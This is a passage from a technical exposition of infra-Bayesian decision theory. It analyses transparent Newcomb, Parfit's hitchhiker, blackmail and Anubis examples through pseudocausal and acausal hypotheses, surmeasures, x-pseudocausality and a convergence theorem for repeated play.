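| 2/2 | Full, takes both; empty, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

All four scores are correct. Omega could mistake a 1/2 agent for a 1/1 agent, and the agent could not expose the error. But the adversary has no reason to choose this error, because it would give the agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

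The empty-box rule also satisfies the 2025 definition. The only optimal policy is 2/1, which is compatible with "full, takes both" and "empty, takes one". The other three policies lead to "full, takes one" or "empty, takes both", neither of which is compatible with 2/1. An agent with policy 2/1 would therefore expose every false prediction. This agrees with the published analysis of the empty-box version, where the construction selects the optimal policy.

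The mistakes are harmless only because a full box is good for the agent. Suppose instead that a "full" Box B contains a debt of $1,000,000, which the agent cannot avoid since it must take Box B either way. If Omega still follows the empty-box rule, policies 1/2 and 2/2 are now optimal, because Omega leaves Box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. Policy 1/1 costs $1,000,000, and policy 2/1 costs $999,000. Omega's rule and the possible histories are the same as before, but the scores change:

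- Policy 1/2 has a worst case of −$1,000,000, because Omega might mistake it for 1/1.
- Policy 2/2 has a worst case of −$999,000, because Omega might mistake it for 2/1.
- Policies 1/1 and 2/1 have worst cases of −$1,000,000 and −$999,000, which are also their true payoffs.

The agent is now indifferent between 2/2, which gains $1,000, and 2/1, which loses $999,000. The problem no longer satisfies the 2025 definition, although only the value of Box B has changed. A causal agent has no difficulty here. Box A always adds $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, and Omega therefore leaves Box B empty.

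### Good situations and bad situations

Kosoy and Appel offer a rule of thumb for perfect predictors. A pseudocausal description can handle problems where the agent must make a bad situation worse so that it never arises, but problems where the agent must make a good situation worse so that it can arise at all need an acausal description.

Both versions of transparent Newcomb fit the rule. Under the empty-box rule, an empty box is the bad situation. The best policy makes it worse by leaving the $1,000 behind, which is why the agent never sees an empty box. Under the full-box rule, a full box is the good situation, and Omega fills the box only if the agent is willing to make that situation $1,000 worse.

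Ordinary blackmail is another case of the first kind. Suppose the earlier blackmailer, who demands $1,000 and targets only people he expects to pay, never predicts wrong. Refusing a threat would make a bad situation much worse, but someone who would refuse never receives one.

| Victim's policy | Blackmailer expects payment | Blackmailer expects refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | No threat, $0 | −$1,000 |
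| Refuse | Nirvana | No threat, $0 | $0 |

If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment, he makes a threat, and the victim proves him wrong by refusing. If he wrongly expects refusal, he makes no threat, and the victim benefits from the mistake but cannot prove him wrong. Both scores are correct, and the agent refuses.

In both kinds of problem, a prediction about what the agent would do in a situation can keep the agent out of that situation. If the situation is bad, a harmful mistake by the predictor puts the agent into it, where the agent can prove the predictor wrong. A harmful mistake about a good situation instead keeps the agent out of it.

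This reasoning fits the 2025 definition more closely than the literal 2020 condition. The history with no threat is compatible with a policy of paying, since the victim has nothing to do in it, but a perfect blackmailer would always threaten a victim who has that policy. Blackmail therefore violates the 2020 condition in the same harmless way as the empty-box rule.

The rule of thumb also overstates the importance of the agent's sacrifice. In the version with the debt, an empty box is the good situation, and the agent keeps it possible by taking both boxes, which it would want to do anyway. The pseudocausal description still fails there. An Omega who wrongly expects the agent to take only one box confronts it with the debt and never lets it see an empty box. The description fails because a false prediction can exclude the agent from the good situation, not because the agent has to sacrifice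 something. The sacrifice in transparent Newcomb explains why causal and evidential agents respond wrongly to a full box by updateless standards.

The rule also doesn't cover every problem with a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays $100 after heads, but paying doesn't affect whether heads is possible. The coin gives the agent a chance to expose a mistake by the predictor, so the problem is pseudocausal even though the agent gives up money in one situation to benefit in another.

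#### Parfit's hitchhiker

The rule predicts that the pseudocausal description should fail for Parfit's hitchhiker in the same way as for transparent Newcomb, if the driver can perfectly predict whether the man will pay. The good situation is being safe at home, and the driver will take the man there only if he is willing to make it slightly worse by paying.

Suppose being home with the money is worth 0.5, being home after paying is worth 0.4, and dying in the desert is worth 0. If the driver never errs, a man who would pay gets home and pays, and a man who would not pay dies. But a man left in the desert never has to decide whether to pay, so the history in which he dies is compatible with both the policy of paying and the policy of not paying.

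| Man's policy | Driver expects payment | Driver expects no payment | Worst case | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Don't pay | Nirvana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem violates the 2020 condition because death in the desert is compatible with a policy of paying and can happen to a man who would not pay, but can never happen to a man who would. It also fails the 2025 definition, because paying is the only optimal policy, yet the only history of not paying, death in the desert, is compatible with paying.

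The difficulty remains once the man is home, even though he then knows that the driver did not expect him to cheat her. When he sees his home, the update gives the case of a driver who expected no payment a probability of zero and adds a constant equal to the value of dying in the desert, which is also zero. The worst case is still 0 whether he pays or not. He would pay if we instead treated a driver who expected no payment as a contradiction, because that case would then count as infinitely good.

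The tie has a more serious effect here than in transparent Newcomb, where the description at least favours taking both boxes when Box B is empty. Both of the man's policies have the same worst case, so the hypothesis doesn't affect his choice, however much weight he gives it. Suppose he is 99% confident in it and gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that the driver rescues everyone. Paying then scores 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and not paying scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. He therefore decides not to pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert if she is as perceptive as he thinks.

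## Descriptions that keep the whole policy

The pseudocausal description of transparent Newcomb fails because the adversary can use a false prediction that the agent has no chance to expose. The direct fix is to leave such predictions out and keep the sets that violated the 2020 condition, accepting that the belief function is then acausal. Θ(1/1) and Θ(1/2) then contain only "full, takes one", while Θ(2/1) and Θ(2/2) contain only their empty-box histories. Each set has one member, so the adversary has no choice to make, and every policy gets its true payoff.

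An unlikely rival hypothesis can no longer make the agent prefer 2/2. If the agent again assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that somebody filled Box B without considering the agent, 2/2 still has a combined score of $4,000, but 1/2 now scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $300,700 = $993,007.

The agent also keeps to its plan once it sees the million. Suppose it had planned to take both boxes if Box B was empty. Taking one box now completes policy 1/2, whose only history is the one with the full box, so this action is worth $1,000,000. Taking both completes policy 2/2, under which a full box has probability zero, so only the $1,000 constant from the empty-box case remains. Under the pseudocausal description, both actions were worth $1,000 at this point.

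### What the direct repair gives up

We can no longer read the hypothesis as a set of ordinary environments. That reading requires every distribution in every set to come from some environment that gives each other policy either a distribution from that policy's own set or a chance of Nirvana. The history "empty, takes both" in Θ(2/2) doesn't meet this requirement, because any environment that produces it for 2/2 also produces it for 1/2.

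An environment needs only the agent's actions, one at a time. The same is true of the supra-POMDPs in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. According to that paper, an agent learning from its environment could run the infra-Bayesian theory as code, which is an advantage over functional decision theory. An acausal hypothesis, by contrast, needs the whole policy before the first observation. The theory's developers describe this as a view in which the agent's policy is a mathematical fact that things in the world can respond to.

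Keeping the policy in the state also makes it riskier for a hypothesis to predict what the agent will do. Suppose we start with an outside description of the world, whose states pair a policy with a history, and update it on the agent having a particular policy. The excluded cases count as the best possible outcome, as in the cosmic ray problem. An agent with two actions in each of ten situations has 1,024 policies. A single distribution spread evenly over them gives each a probability of less than 0.1%, so after the update every policy gets more than 99.9% of the maximum reward, whatever it leads to. Slight differences in how likely the policies are can then outweigh large differences in their payoffs. The remedy is again to include a separate possibility for each policy.

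Choosing, updating and combining hypotheses all work for acausal belief functions, so an agent could use them as they are. In 2020, Kosoy and Appel also described two ways to recover the interpretation in terms of environments, either by changing the problem slightly or by changing what counts as an environment.

### An exploration coin

In the first approach, the agent forms an intention on seeing the box, and then a coin is flipped. The agent does what it intended if the coin lands on "act normally", and the opposite if it lands on "explore". Omega knows how the coin landed, and on "explore" it also reverses its own decision, filling a box it would have left empty or leaving empty one it would have filled. The hard-coded prediction is about the agent's intentions, and the agent reaches Nirvana if it intends something that Omega did not expect.

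Suppose the coin says "explore" 1% of the time. If Omega's prediction is correct, the payoffs are:

| Intended policy (if full / if empty) | Act normally (99%) | Explore (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 | Empty, takes both: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| 1/2 | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 | Empty, takes one: $0 | $990,000 |
| 2/1 | Empty, takes one: $0 | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
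| 2/2 | Empty, takes both: $1,000 | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

Now consider one round in which the agent intends 1/2 but Omega wrongly expects 2/2. If the coin says "act normally", Omega leaves Box B empty, the agent takes both boxes for $1,000, and nobody discovers the mistake. If the coin says "explore", Omega expects the agent's intention to take both boxes to turn into taking one, so it fills Box B. The agent sees the million and intends to take only that box. The coin makes it reach for both, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction, so it goes to Nirvana. The false prediction is therefore worth

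0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞,

and the adversary avoids it.

The same happens with every other false prediction. Whatever Omega expects, Box B is in one state when the coin lands on "act normally" and in the other when it lands on "explore". The agent has some chance of seeing each state, so any difference between its intentions and the prediction has some chance of being exposed. All four policies receive their true payoffs, and the agent intends to take one box when Box B is full.

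This costs the agent about $10,000 on average, because Omega leaves the box empty in 1% of rounds even for an agent with the right intentions. Oddly, the coin also makes 1/1 worth $10 more than 1/2. An agent with either policy sees an empty box only when the coin is about to reverse its intention, so it should intend to take one box to end up taking both.

The repair also relies on the infinite reward. Suppose a contradiction counted only as $1,000,000, the largest payoff in the table. The false prediction of 2/2 would then be worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 to an agent with policy 1/2. A 2/2 agent earns the same amount, so the two policies would tie again in a single round. An agent that played many rounds could still break the tie.

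### Events with probability zero that remain possible

In their other approach, Kosoy and Appel keep the agent's actions unchanged. They start with an Omega that has a small error rate and examine what happens as that rate shrinks to zero.

Suppose the agent has policy 1/2, and Omega fills the box wrongly with probability ε. If Omega expects 1/2, the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability 1 − ε and $1,000 with probability ε. If Omega wrongly expects 2/2, then with probability 1 − ε the agent finds the box empty and gets $1,000, and with probability ε it finds the box full, takes only that box and reaches Nirvana.

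| Error rate ε | Value if Omega expects 1/2 | Value if Omega expects 2/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $990,010 | Infinite |
| 1 in 1,000 | $999,001 | Infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About $999,999 | Infinite |
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The middle column approaches its final value smoothly as ε shrinks. The last column is infinite for every positive ε but drops to $1,000 when ε is zero.

Suppose the agent knows only that ε is greater than 0 and no more than 0.01. The corresponding set of environments leads to the right choice, policy 1/2. That policy's worst-case expected payoff is $990,010, at ε = 0.01. Policy 2/2 has an expected payoff of $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000 when Omega predicts it correctly. This payoff can be arbitrarily close to $1,000 but never reaches it. The earlier proof that no choice of environments can separate the two policies doesn't apply here, because it assumed that some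 environment attains the lowest payoff.

However, the theory requires sets to contain their limits. Adding a limit is usually harmless, because a finite expected payoff changes smoothly with the probabilities. Here the limit is a perfect Omega who wrongly expects policy 2/2, and adding it lowers the score of policy 1/2 to $1,000.

The order of operations matters. Suppose we first work out which distributions the agent might face, then discard all those with a chance of Nirvana, and only then add the limits. For policy 1/2, the remaining distributions give a full box with probability 1 − ε and an empty one with probability ε. Their limit is a full box with certainty, which is what we want. Kosoy and Appel concluded that the adversary should be able to use a limit without Nirvana only if it can approach that limit through possibilities without Nirvana.

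They achieve this with a *surmeasure*, which consists of a measure that assigns amounts of probability as usual and a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive probability must be labeled "possible", but a history with probability zero may have either label. If a history is labeled "possible" and has probability zero, we write its probability as 0⁺ and treat it as infinitely small but not absent. A *survironment* is an environment that allows such events.

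When ε shrinks to zero and Omega wrongly expects 2/2, the limit for an agent with policy 1/2 is now:

- Box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes, with probability 1.
- Box B is full and the agent takes one, leading to Nirvana, with probability 0⁺.

Any possibility of Nirvana gives infinite value, so the limit is infinite, like every value before it, and the adversary still avoids the false prediction. When the prediction is correct, nothing leads to Nirvana, so there is nothing to label and the agent gets its ordinary payoff. Policy 1/2 therefore scores $1,000,000 against a perfect Omega, and 2/2 scores $1,000.

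We can get the same result by changing how we measure the distance between two possibilities. Let d be the ordinary distance, which is small when the probabilities are close. Let t be the length of the shortest history that ends in Nirvana and is possible under one but impossible under the other, and let γ be a fixed number between 0 and 1. The new distance is

max(d, γ^t).

If γ = 0.9 and the agent could reach Nirvana at the second step, the new distance between an Omega who errs with probability ε and one who cannot err is at least 0.9² = 0.81, however small ε is. The erring Omegas therefore don't converge to the one who cannot err as ε shrinks. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding every limit this distance requires to the ordinary measures gives exactly the surmeasures.

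The labels make the agent's choice depend on whether an event is impossible or just very unlikely. In 2025, Kosoy related surmeasures to an idealised version of her decision rule, in which any positive chance of contradiction rules out a prediction. She thinks this version is incompatible with learning because it depends discontinuously on probabilities.

### Translating between kinds of hypothesis

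Two theorems from 2020 show that these constructions work beyond the examples. In both, Kosoy and Appel translate a hypothesis without Nirvana into one with Nirvana and back.

In the first theorem, we add Nirvana to any pseudocausal hypothesis wherever the agent's action departs from the history. The result is always a causal hypothesis, meaning a set of ordinary environments could have generated it. Deleting everything with a chance of Nirvana then recovers the original hypothesis, and the same deletion turns any other causal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one. Pseudocausal hypotheses are therefore exactly what remains of sets of environments once we ignore the possibilities that the adversary would avoid.

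The second theorem does the same for acausal hypotheses, using surmeasures. Wherever a departure from the history would lead to Nirvana with probability zero, we mark that Nirvana as possible. The result corresponds to a set of survironments, and deleting every possible Nirvana again returns the original hypothesis. For transparent Newcomb, this turns the four one-history sets from the start of this account of the repairs into survironments in which every harmful false prediction has a 0⁺ chance of being exposed.

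Adding Nirvana and then deleting it always returns the hypothesis we started with. Deleting Nirvana and then adding it back may not, because different hypotheses with Nirvana can become identical once we delete it. Kosoy and Appel remark that the correspondence becomes one-to-one if Nirvana gives the maximum reward in every later round instead of an infinite reward.

The theorems let us describe the same problem with or without Nirvana. Someone who finds Nirvana artificial can delete it and work with belief functions directly. Keeping it lets the agent believe that it is in some environment, but for a problem like transparent Newcomb we must then also accept possible events with probability zero.

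### Worst-case choice that reproduces updateless choice

A further theorem connects acausal hypotheses with updateless decision theory. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. For each policy π, collect the distributions over histories that π produces in the members of S. Kosoy and Appel prove that these collections can always serve as an acausal hypothesis Θ, provided that S meets a continuity condition. They also prove that, for every way of assigning payoffs to histories, the same policies are best under both descriptions:

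the policies that maximise the lowest expected payoff over S = the policies with the highest score under Θ.

If S has only one member, the agent has no worst case to find and chooses exactly as an updateless agent does. The theorem does not require an accurate predictor, since a policy-dependent environment can include any error rate or ignore the policy altogether.

With more than one member, the agent combines updateless choice with caution about which problem it faces. Suppose it knows that Omega is perfect but not whether Omega follows the full-box rule or the empty-box rule. We can put both in S:

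| Policy (if full / if empty) | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/1 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| 2/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent adopts 1/1, which gets the million under either rule. An updateless agent with a single probability distribution would usually choose 1/1 too, but it would switch to 2/1 if it gave the empty-box rule a probability above about 99.9%. The worst-case agent assigns no such probability, so it gives up the chance of an extra $1,000.

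The theorem shows that acausal hypotheses can represent any such problem, though here too the modeller supplies the link between policy and outcome.

### How far ahead Omega may look

The continuity condition limits how much a policy's choices in the distant future can affect the present. Two policies are close if they first differ at a late time. The condition requires close policies to have close sets of possible distributions. Two sets are close if every member of each is near some member of the other. Differences between histories also count for less the later they occur.

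Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with repeated Newcomb. Suppose Omega fills Box B in a given round if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in the next 100 rounds. If the agent changes its plan for round 1,000,000, the box's contents can change only from about round 999,900 onwards. This change is small, so the condition allows this Omega.

Now suppose Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in every round forever. One agent always takes one box, and another does so until round 1,000,000 and then takes both boxes once. The first always finds a full box and the second never does, so their histories differ from the first round. The difference would be just as large however late the single deviation came, so the condition rules out this Omega.

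Omega may still consult the agent's entire policy, as long as the influence of later choices fades. One could then predict Omega's current behavior to any desired accuracy from the agent's plans up to some finite time.

The condition helps guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose a benefactor makes generous payments in every round if and only if he predicts that the agent will pay him a single fee of $1,000 at some point. If the agent values later money less, paying the fee one round later is always better, but never paying it leaves the agent with nothing, so no policy is best. The benefactor violates the condition because his payment in the first round depends on whether the agent pays extremely late or never.

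For a set S of policy-dependent environments, the same limit must work for every member. A finite set satisfies this if each member does, but an infinite set might not. Suppose S contains an Omega who looks one round ahead, another who looks two rounds ahead, and so on without end. Each Omega meets the condition, but no single finite time is enough for all of them.

### Allowing false predictions at a limited cost

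In 2021, the theory's developers asked again how much we lose by making an acausal hypothesis pseudocausal. Their translation deletes the policy from each acausal state and keeps the history. The states then no longer record what the agent would do, so predictors may be wrong. The result is always pseudocausal, but the agent's scores may fall. For transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, the translation produces the failed description again.

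The loss can be large even if the agent has some chance of exposing a false prediction. In the developers' example, an agent dies in Egypt and comes before the god Anubis, who either admits it to the afterlife or has the monster Ammit devour it. Anubis judges the agent on what it would do in a situation that rarely arises in the afterlife.

We can add some numbers. Suppose Anubis admits 90% of those he expects to behave well in that situation and 10% of those he expects to behave badly, and that the situation arises for 1% of those he admits. Let the afterlife be worth u, being devoured 0, and a contradiction 1. An agent who would behave well can expect

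if Anubis predicts correctly: 0.9 × u,
if Anubis wrongly expects bad behaviour: 0.099 × u + 0.001 × 1.

If u = 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the adversary chooses the false prediction. The agent has only a 0.1% chance of proving Anubis wrong, which does not make up for a much greater risk of being devoured. The adversary has a reason to choose the false prediction whenever u is greater than 1/801.

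The developers therefore defined a weaker form of the condition, *x-pseudocausality*, where x is a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. For hypotheses made of sets of probability distributions, it requires that for all policies π and π′, and every distribution P in Θ(π),

P(histories incompatible with π′) ≥ x × (distance from P to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′)).

Suppose the agent follows π′ but the predictor expects π. The left side is the probability that the agent exposes the mistake. The distance on the right measures how much the mistake changes what happens. It is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. So a predictor whose mistakes have large effects must leave the agent a reasonable chance of exposing them. Setting x = 1 gives the full condition for the version where a contradiction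 gives the maximum reward, and smaller values of x make it weaker.

In the Anubis example, the chance of exposure is 0.001 and the distance is 0.801, so the condition holds for x up to 0.001/0.801 = 1/801. This is the same number as before, as a general result predicts. If a hypothesis is x-pseudocausal and all ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and x, deleting the policy from the state leaves every policy's score unchanged. We can therefore preserve the scores either by ensuring that mistakes about rare situations have only small effects or by having the agent value ordinary outcomes very little compared with a contradiction.

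Scaling down the ordinary payoffs also strengthens the pull towards unlikely actions seen in the cosmic ray problem. With an infinite reward, a policy becomes infinitely attractive if a hypothesis contains no distribution that assigns probability 1 to the agent following it. The developers describe a trade-off in which a greater reward for contradictions lets the pseudocausal form represent more problems but makes the agent more eager to defy predictions.

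No such scaling is enough for transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega. If Omega expects 2/2 and the agent follows 1/2, the agent has no chance of exposing the mistake, so the left side is 0. The mistake changes the probability of a full box from 1 to 0, so the distance is 1. The condition then requires 0 ≥ x, which is false for every positive x.

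## What a small rate of error changes

If Omega never fills Box B by accident, an agent it wrongly expects to take both boxes never sees the box full, so the agent cannot prove Omega wrong. Suppose instead that Omega sometimes fills the box by accident. If it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million, it always fills Box B. If it expects the agent to take both, it fills Box B with probability ε and otherwise leaves it empty. A 2025 analysis of repeated Newcomb-like games uses this version, in which Omega errs in only one direction.

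We need to distinguish two kinds of mistake. A *slip* is an accident that the problem itself includes, with a known probability ε. As before, the adversary may also choose to make a prediction false when we score a policy.

If the adversary chooses no false prediction, agents with policies 1/1 and 1/2 get $1,000,000. An agent with policy 2/2 usually finds an empty box but sometimes profits from a slip, so it can expect

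ε × $1,001,000 + (1 − ε) × $1,000 = $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000.

Policy 2/1 earns $1,000 less than this whenever the box is empty. Taking one box on seeing the million is therefore better as long as

$1,000,000 > $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000, or ε < 0.999.

The bound is so high because taking both boxes gains only $1,000 and risks losing $1,000,000. Even if Omega made this error 99% of the time, 2/2 would earn $991,000, which is $9,000 less than 1/2. The bound is lower if Omega also has probability ε of mistakenly leaving the box empty for agents it expects to take one box. Policy 1/2 then earns $1,000,000 − ε × $999,000, and it beats 2/2 only if ε is below 999/1999, or just under one half.

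### One round

Slips give the agent a chance to contradict the false prediction that caused the problem. If Omega wrongly expects 2/2 from an agent with policy 1/2, it now shows the agent a full box with probability ε, and the agent takes only that box.

The problem is now pseudocausal for every ε above zero. An agent with policy 2/2 has two possible histories, "empty, takes both" and "full, takes both", and no other policy is compatible with both. Likewise, only 2/1 is compatible with both of its possible histories. Policies 1/1 and 1/2 both allow only the history "full, takes one", but they lead to the same distribution. Both the 2020 condition and the 2025 definition therefore hold.

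Whether this is enough for a single round depends on how much a contradiction is worth. For ε = 0.01, the table compares an infinite reward with the version that removes probability, where a contradiction is worth as much as the best ordinary outcome ($1,001,000 here).

| Policy (if full / if empty) | True payoff | Score if a contradiction is worth infinity | Score if a contradiction is worth $1,001,000 |
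|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,010 |
| 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| 2/1 | $10,010 | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| 2/2 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

With the infinite reward, every score is correct, as it would be for any other positive ε. With the finite reward, 1/2 still ties with 2/2, because the two agents differ only when a slip fills the box. A 2/2 agent then takes $1,001,000, and a 1/2 agent produces a contradiction, which counts as the same amount. The adversary can therefore limit the 1/2 agent to $11,000 by choosing the false prediction, and in one round the slip gains that agent nothing over 2/2.

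### Many rounds

Repeating the game breaks the tie between the two policies. To follow the 2025 calculation, we measure losses on a scale from 0 for getting $1,001,000 to 1 for getting nothing. Getting $1,000,000 is then a loss of α = 1/1001 (about 0.001), and getting $1,000 is a loss of β = 1000/1001 (about 0.999). In a single round, both policies have a worst-case loss of (1 − ε)β.

Now let the agent play two rounds and average its losses. An agent with policy 2/2 does worst if Omega predicts it correctly. It finds two empty boxes with probability (1 − ε)², for an average loss of β. With probability 2ε(1 − ε) it finds one full box, for an average of β/2, and with probability ε² it finds two and loses nothing. The expected loss is

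(1 − ε)²β + 2ε(1 − ε)(β/2) = (1 − ε)β,

the same as in one round. Against an agent with policy 1/2, the adversary can choose the false prediction twice. Both predictions go unexposed only if Omega doesn't slip in either round, so the expected loss is (1 − ε)²β, which is smaller. If Omega slips even once, the agent's contradiction removes the whole history, including the losses in the other round.

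With ε = 0.01, the two-round scores differ by about $9,900 per round. In the errorless case, a 1% weight on a rival hypothesis was enough to make the agent prefer 2/2, but only by $3.

Over n rounds, the worst-case loss for 2/2 stays at (1 − ε)β, while an adversary who mispredicts a 1/2 agent every time causes a loss of only (1 − ε)ⁿβ, which shrinks to zero. The adversary does better in a long game by mispredicting less often. If it predicts correctly in most rounds, the agent's average loss approaches α, its true loss. According to the 2025 analysis, 1/2 is therefore the best policy with enough rounds.

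#### How many rounds it takes

We can work out the adversary's best mixture exactly. What follows is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose the adversary chooses the false prediction 2/2 in k of the n rounds and predicts correctly in the rest. The history survives with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the average loss in it is [kβ + (n − k)α]/n. The worst case for policy 1/2 is therefore

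the maximum over k from 0 to n of (1 − ε)ᵏ × [kβ + (n − k)α]/n.

The adversary gains nothing by waiting to see what happens, since only one history survives for each sequence of predictions. For ε = 0.01, the results are:

| Rounds | False predictions in the worst case | Worst-case loss for 1/2 | Worst-case loss for 2/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
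| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

The adversary can usefully make about 1/ε false predictions, here about 100, however long the game lasts. After that, the added risk of exposure from another false prediction outweighs what it would add to the loss. The predictions can therefore be false in nearly every round of a 100-round game, but in fewer than one in a hundred rounds of a 10,000-round game.

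A single false prediction multiplies the surviving probability by 1 − ε and raises the average loss from α to α + (β − α)/n. Because that increase shrinks as n grows, the adversary makes no false predictions once n reaches 999(1 − ε)/ε, which is 98,901 rounds for ε = 0.01. From then on, the score of policy 1/2 is exactly its true payoff of $1,000,000 per round.

The same formula corrects a detail of the published two-round calculation, which assumes that the adversary always mispredicts twice. That is the worst case only if ε is below about one half. For larger ε, the expected loss is greater if the adversary mispredicts once, at (1 − ε)/2.

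### The convergence theorem

The 2025 theorem extends this result to every problem that meets the 2025 definition of pseudocausality. The agent plays the same game of finite length again and again, and it values later rounds less. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, its total loss is

(1 − γ) × (L₁ + γL₂ + γ²L₃ + …),

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses in each round. This is a weighted average, and the weights become more even as γ approaches 1. Let ν be the policy-dependent environment for one round and M the model that removes probability after a contradiction and allows a new prediction in every round. If ν is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1,

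(lowest worst-case loss in M) − (lowest expected loss in ν) → 0.

If we choose a policy for each γ so that its worst-case loss in M approaches the lowest possible, then its expected loss in ν also approaches the lowest possible.

The first half of the proof is that no policy has a lower loss in M than in ν, because the adversary can always predict correctly. For the second half, let the agent follow the optimal policy π\* from the definition in every round, and let L\* be its expected loss per round. Pseudocausality guarantees that the adversary risks a contradiction whenever it makes π\* lose more than L\* in a round. Only finitely many ways of doing this matter, so there is a number c below 1 such that a history survives each of these rounds with probability at most c.

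Suppose the adversary does this in m rounds. The total loss is at most cᵐ, because at most that much probability survives. It is also at most about L\* plus the weight of m rounds, which is at most 1 − γᵐ. The first bound is close to zero when m is large, and the second is close to L\* when m is small, because a few rounds carry little weight when γ is near 1. The adversary therefore cannot keep the loss above L\* in the limit.

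#### From the theorem to a learning agent

The theorem does not provide a rate of convergence. Its proof depends on c, which differs between problems and can be arbitrarily close to 1. For transparent Newcomb with slips, c is 1 − ε, so a more accurate Omega requires a more patient agent. In this case, the formula for n rounds gives a worst-case loss of roughly 0.37/(εn) between about 1/ε and 100/ε rounds.

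The theorem also does not provide a practical algorithm for finding the best policy in M. It only compares that policy with the best policy in ν. Each state of M includes a predicted policy, so every additional situation in which the agent has two options doubles the number of predictions to consider.

The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the right model. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 work helps remove this assumption. They define the *regret* of a policy under a hypothesis as the best payoff any policy could guarantee under that hypothesis minus the payoff this policy guarantees. A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if a policy can be chosen for each γ so that its regret under every hypothesis in the collection approaches zero as γ approaches 1. They prove that an agent will learn any learnable collection if it gives each hypothesis some weight and picks the policy with the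 best combined score. If M belongs to such a collection, the agent's loss in M approaches the minimum, and by the 2025 theorem so does its loss in the real game.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives rates for a related kind of problem, in which each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each action. The actual distribution may be a different member of the set each time, depending on everything that has happened so far. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an algorithm with low regret under all of them earns an average reward close to or above the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. But these sets contain only complete distributions and depend only on the current action. Transparent Newcomb does not fit this form without some translation, because the agent responds to what it sees and contradictions remove probability.

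*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements an agent in working code. The agent handles only stateless choices with finitely many outcomes, including some Newcomb-like ones. It stores a single infra-Bayesian belief and a model of the type of environment it is in. It shows that the theory can be run on small problems, but it is still far from an algorithm for every problem the theorem covers.

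### After the rescue

Errors also affect how an agent should update. While trying to work out Parfit's hitchhiker, a reader of the theory's first technical post asked whether a man who is safely home should treat the possibility that the driver expected him not to pay as a contradiction, and therefore as infinitely good.

One of the theory's developers replied that he should not. As we saw for a perfect driver, the update only sets this case's probability and constant to zero.

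The developer then worked through a driver who is right 99% of the time. As before, being home is worth 0.5 to a man who keeps his money and 0.4 to one who pays, and death is worth 0. If we use the acausal description, which records the whole policy, a man who would pay is home with probability 0.99 and a man who would not is home with probability 0.01. After the update, the values are

pay: 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396,
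don't pay: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The man pays. He keeps the probability of 0.01 even though he is certainly home, because it reflects how rarely a man who would not pay gets there.

With hard-coded predictions, the result depends on N, the value of Nirvana:

| Man's action at home | Driver expected payment | Driver expected no payment | Worst case if N = 100 | Worst case if N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
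| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Don't pay | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Both values are right when N is 100. When N is 1, the man still pays, but paying seems worth 0.01 instead of 0.396. The developer found these numbers suspiciously close and warned that small changes to the problem could lead the agent to the wrong decision.

For example, suppose the man gives some weight to the hypothesis that the driver rescues everyone, in which case he would do better to keep his money. With the correct values, he should stop paying only if this weight exceeds about 80%. With N = 1, he stops at about 5%. If N is 0.5, which is the value of the best ordinary outcome, paying and not paying tie at 0.005, just as 1/2 and 2/2 tied in a single round of transparent Newcomb.

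An ordinary Bayesian update within each environment would be worse still. The man would rescale both probabilities of being home to one. Paying would then be worth 0.4 in the worst case and not paying 0.5, so he would keep his money even if N were infinite. In the worst case for not paying, the driver would have expected him to cheat and rescued him by accident, and the update would have discarded the information that this hardly ever happens.

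Repetition helps the agent with two boxes but not the hitchhiker. The 2025 theorem assumes that a new round begins whatever happened in the last one, but a hitchhiker who dies in the desert never meets another driver. He has to decide correctly the first time, which requires an acausal description or a large enough N. If the driver is 99% accurate, N must be at least 39.6 for paying to receive its full value, and this minimum rises proportionally as the driver's errors become rarer.

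### Predictors that are almost perfect

The pseudocausal description fails only when ε is exactly zero, and no real predictor is perfect. Whether the failure still matters in practice depends on how the theory treats contradictions and on what kind of errors the predictor makes.

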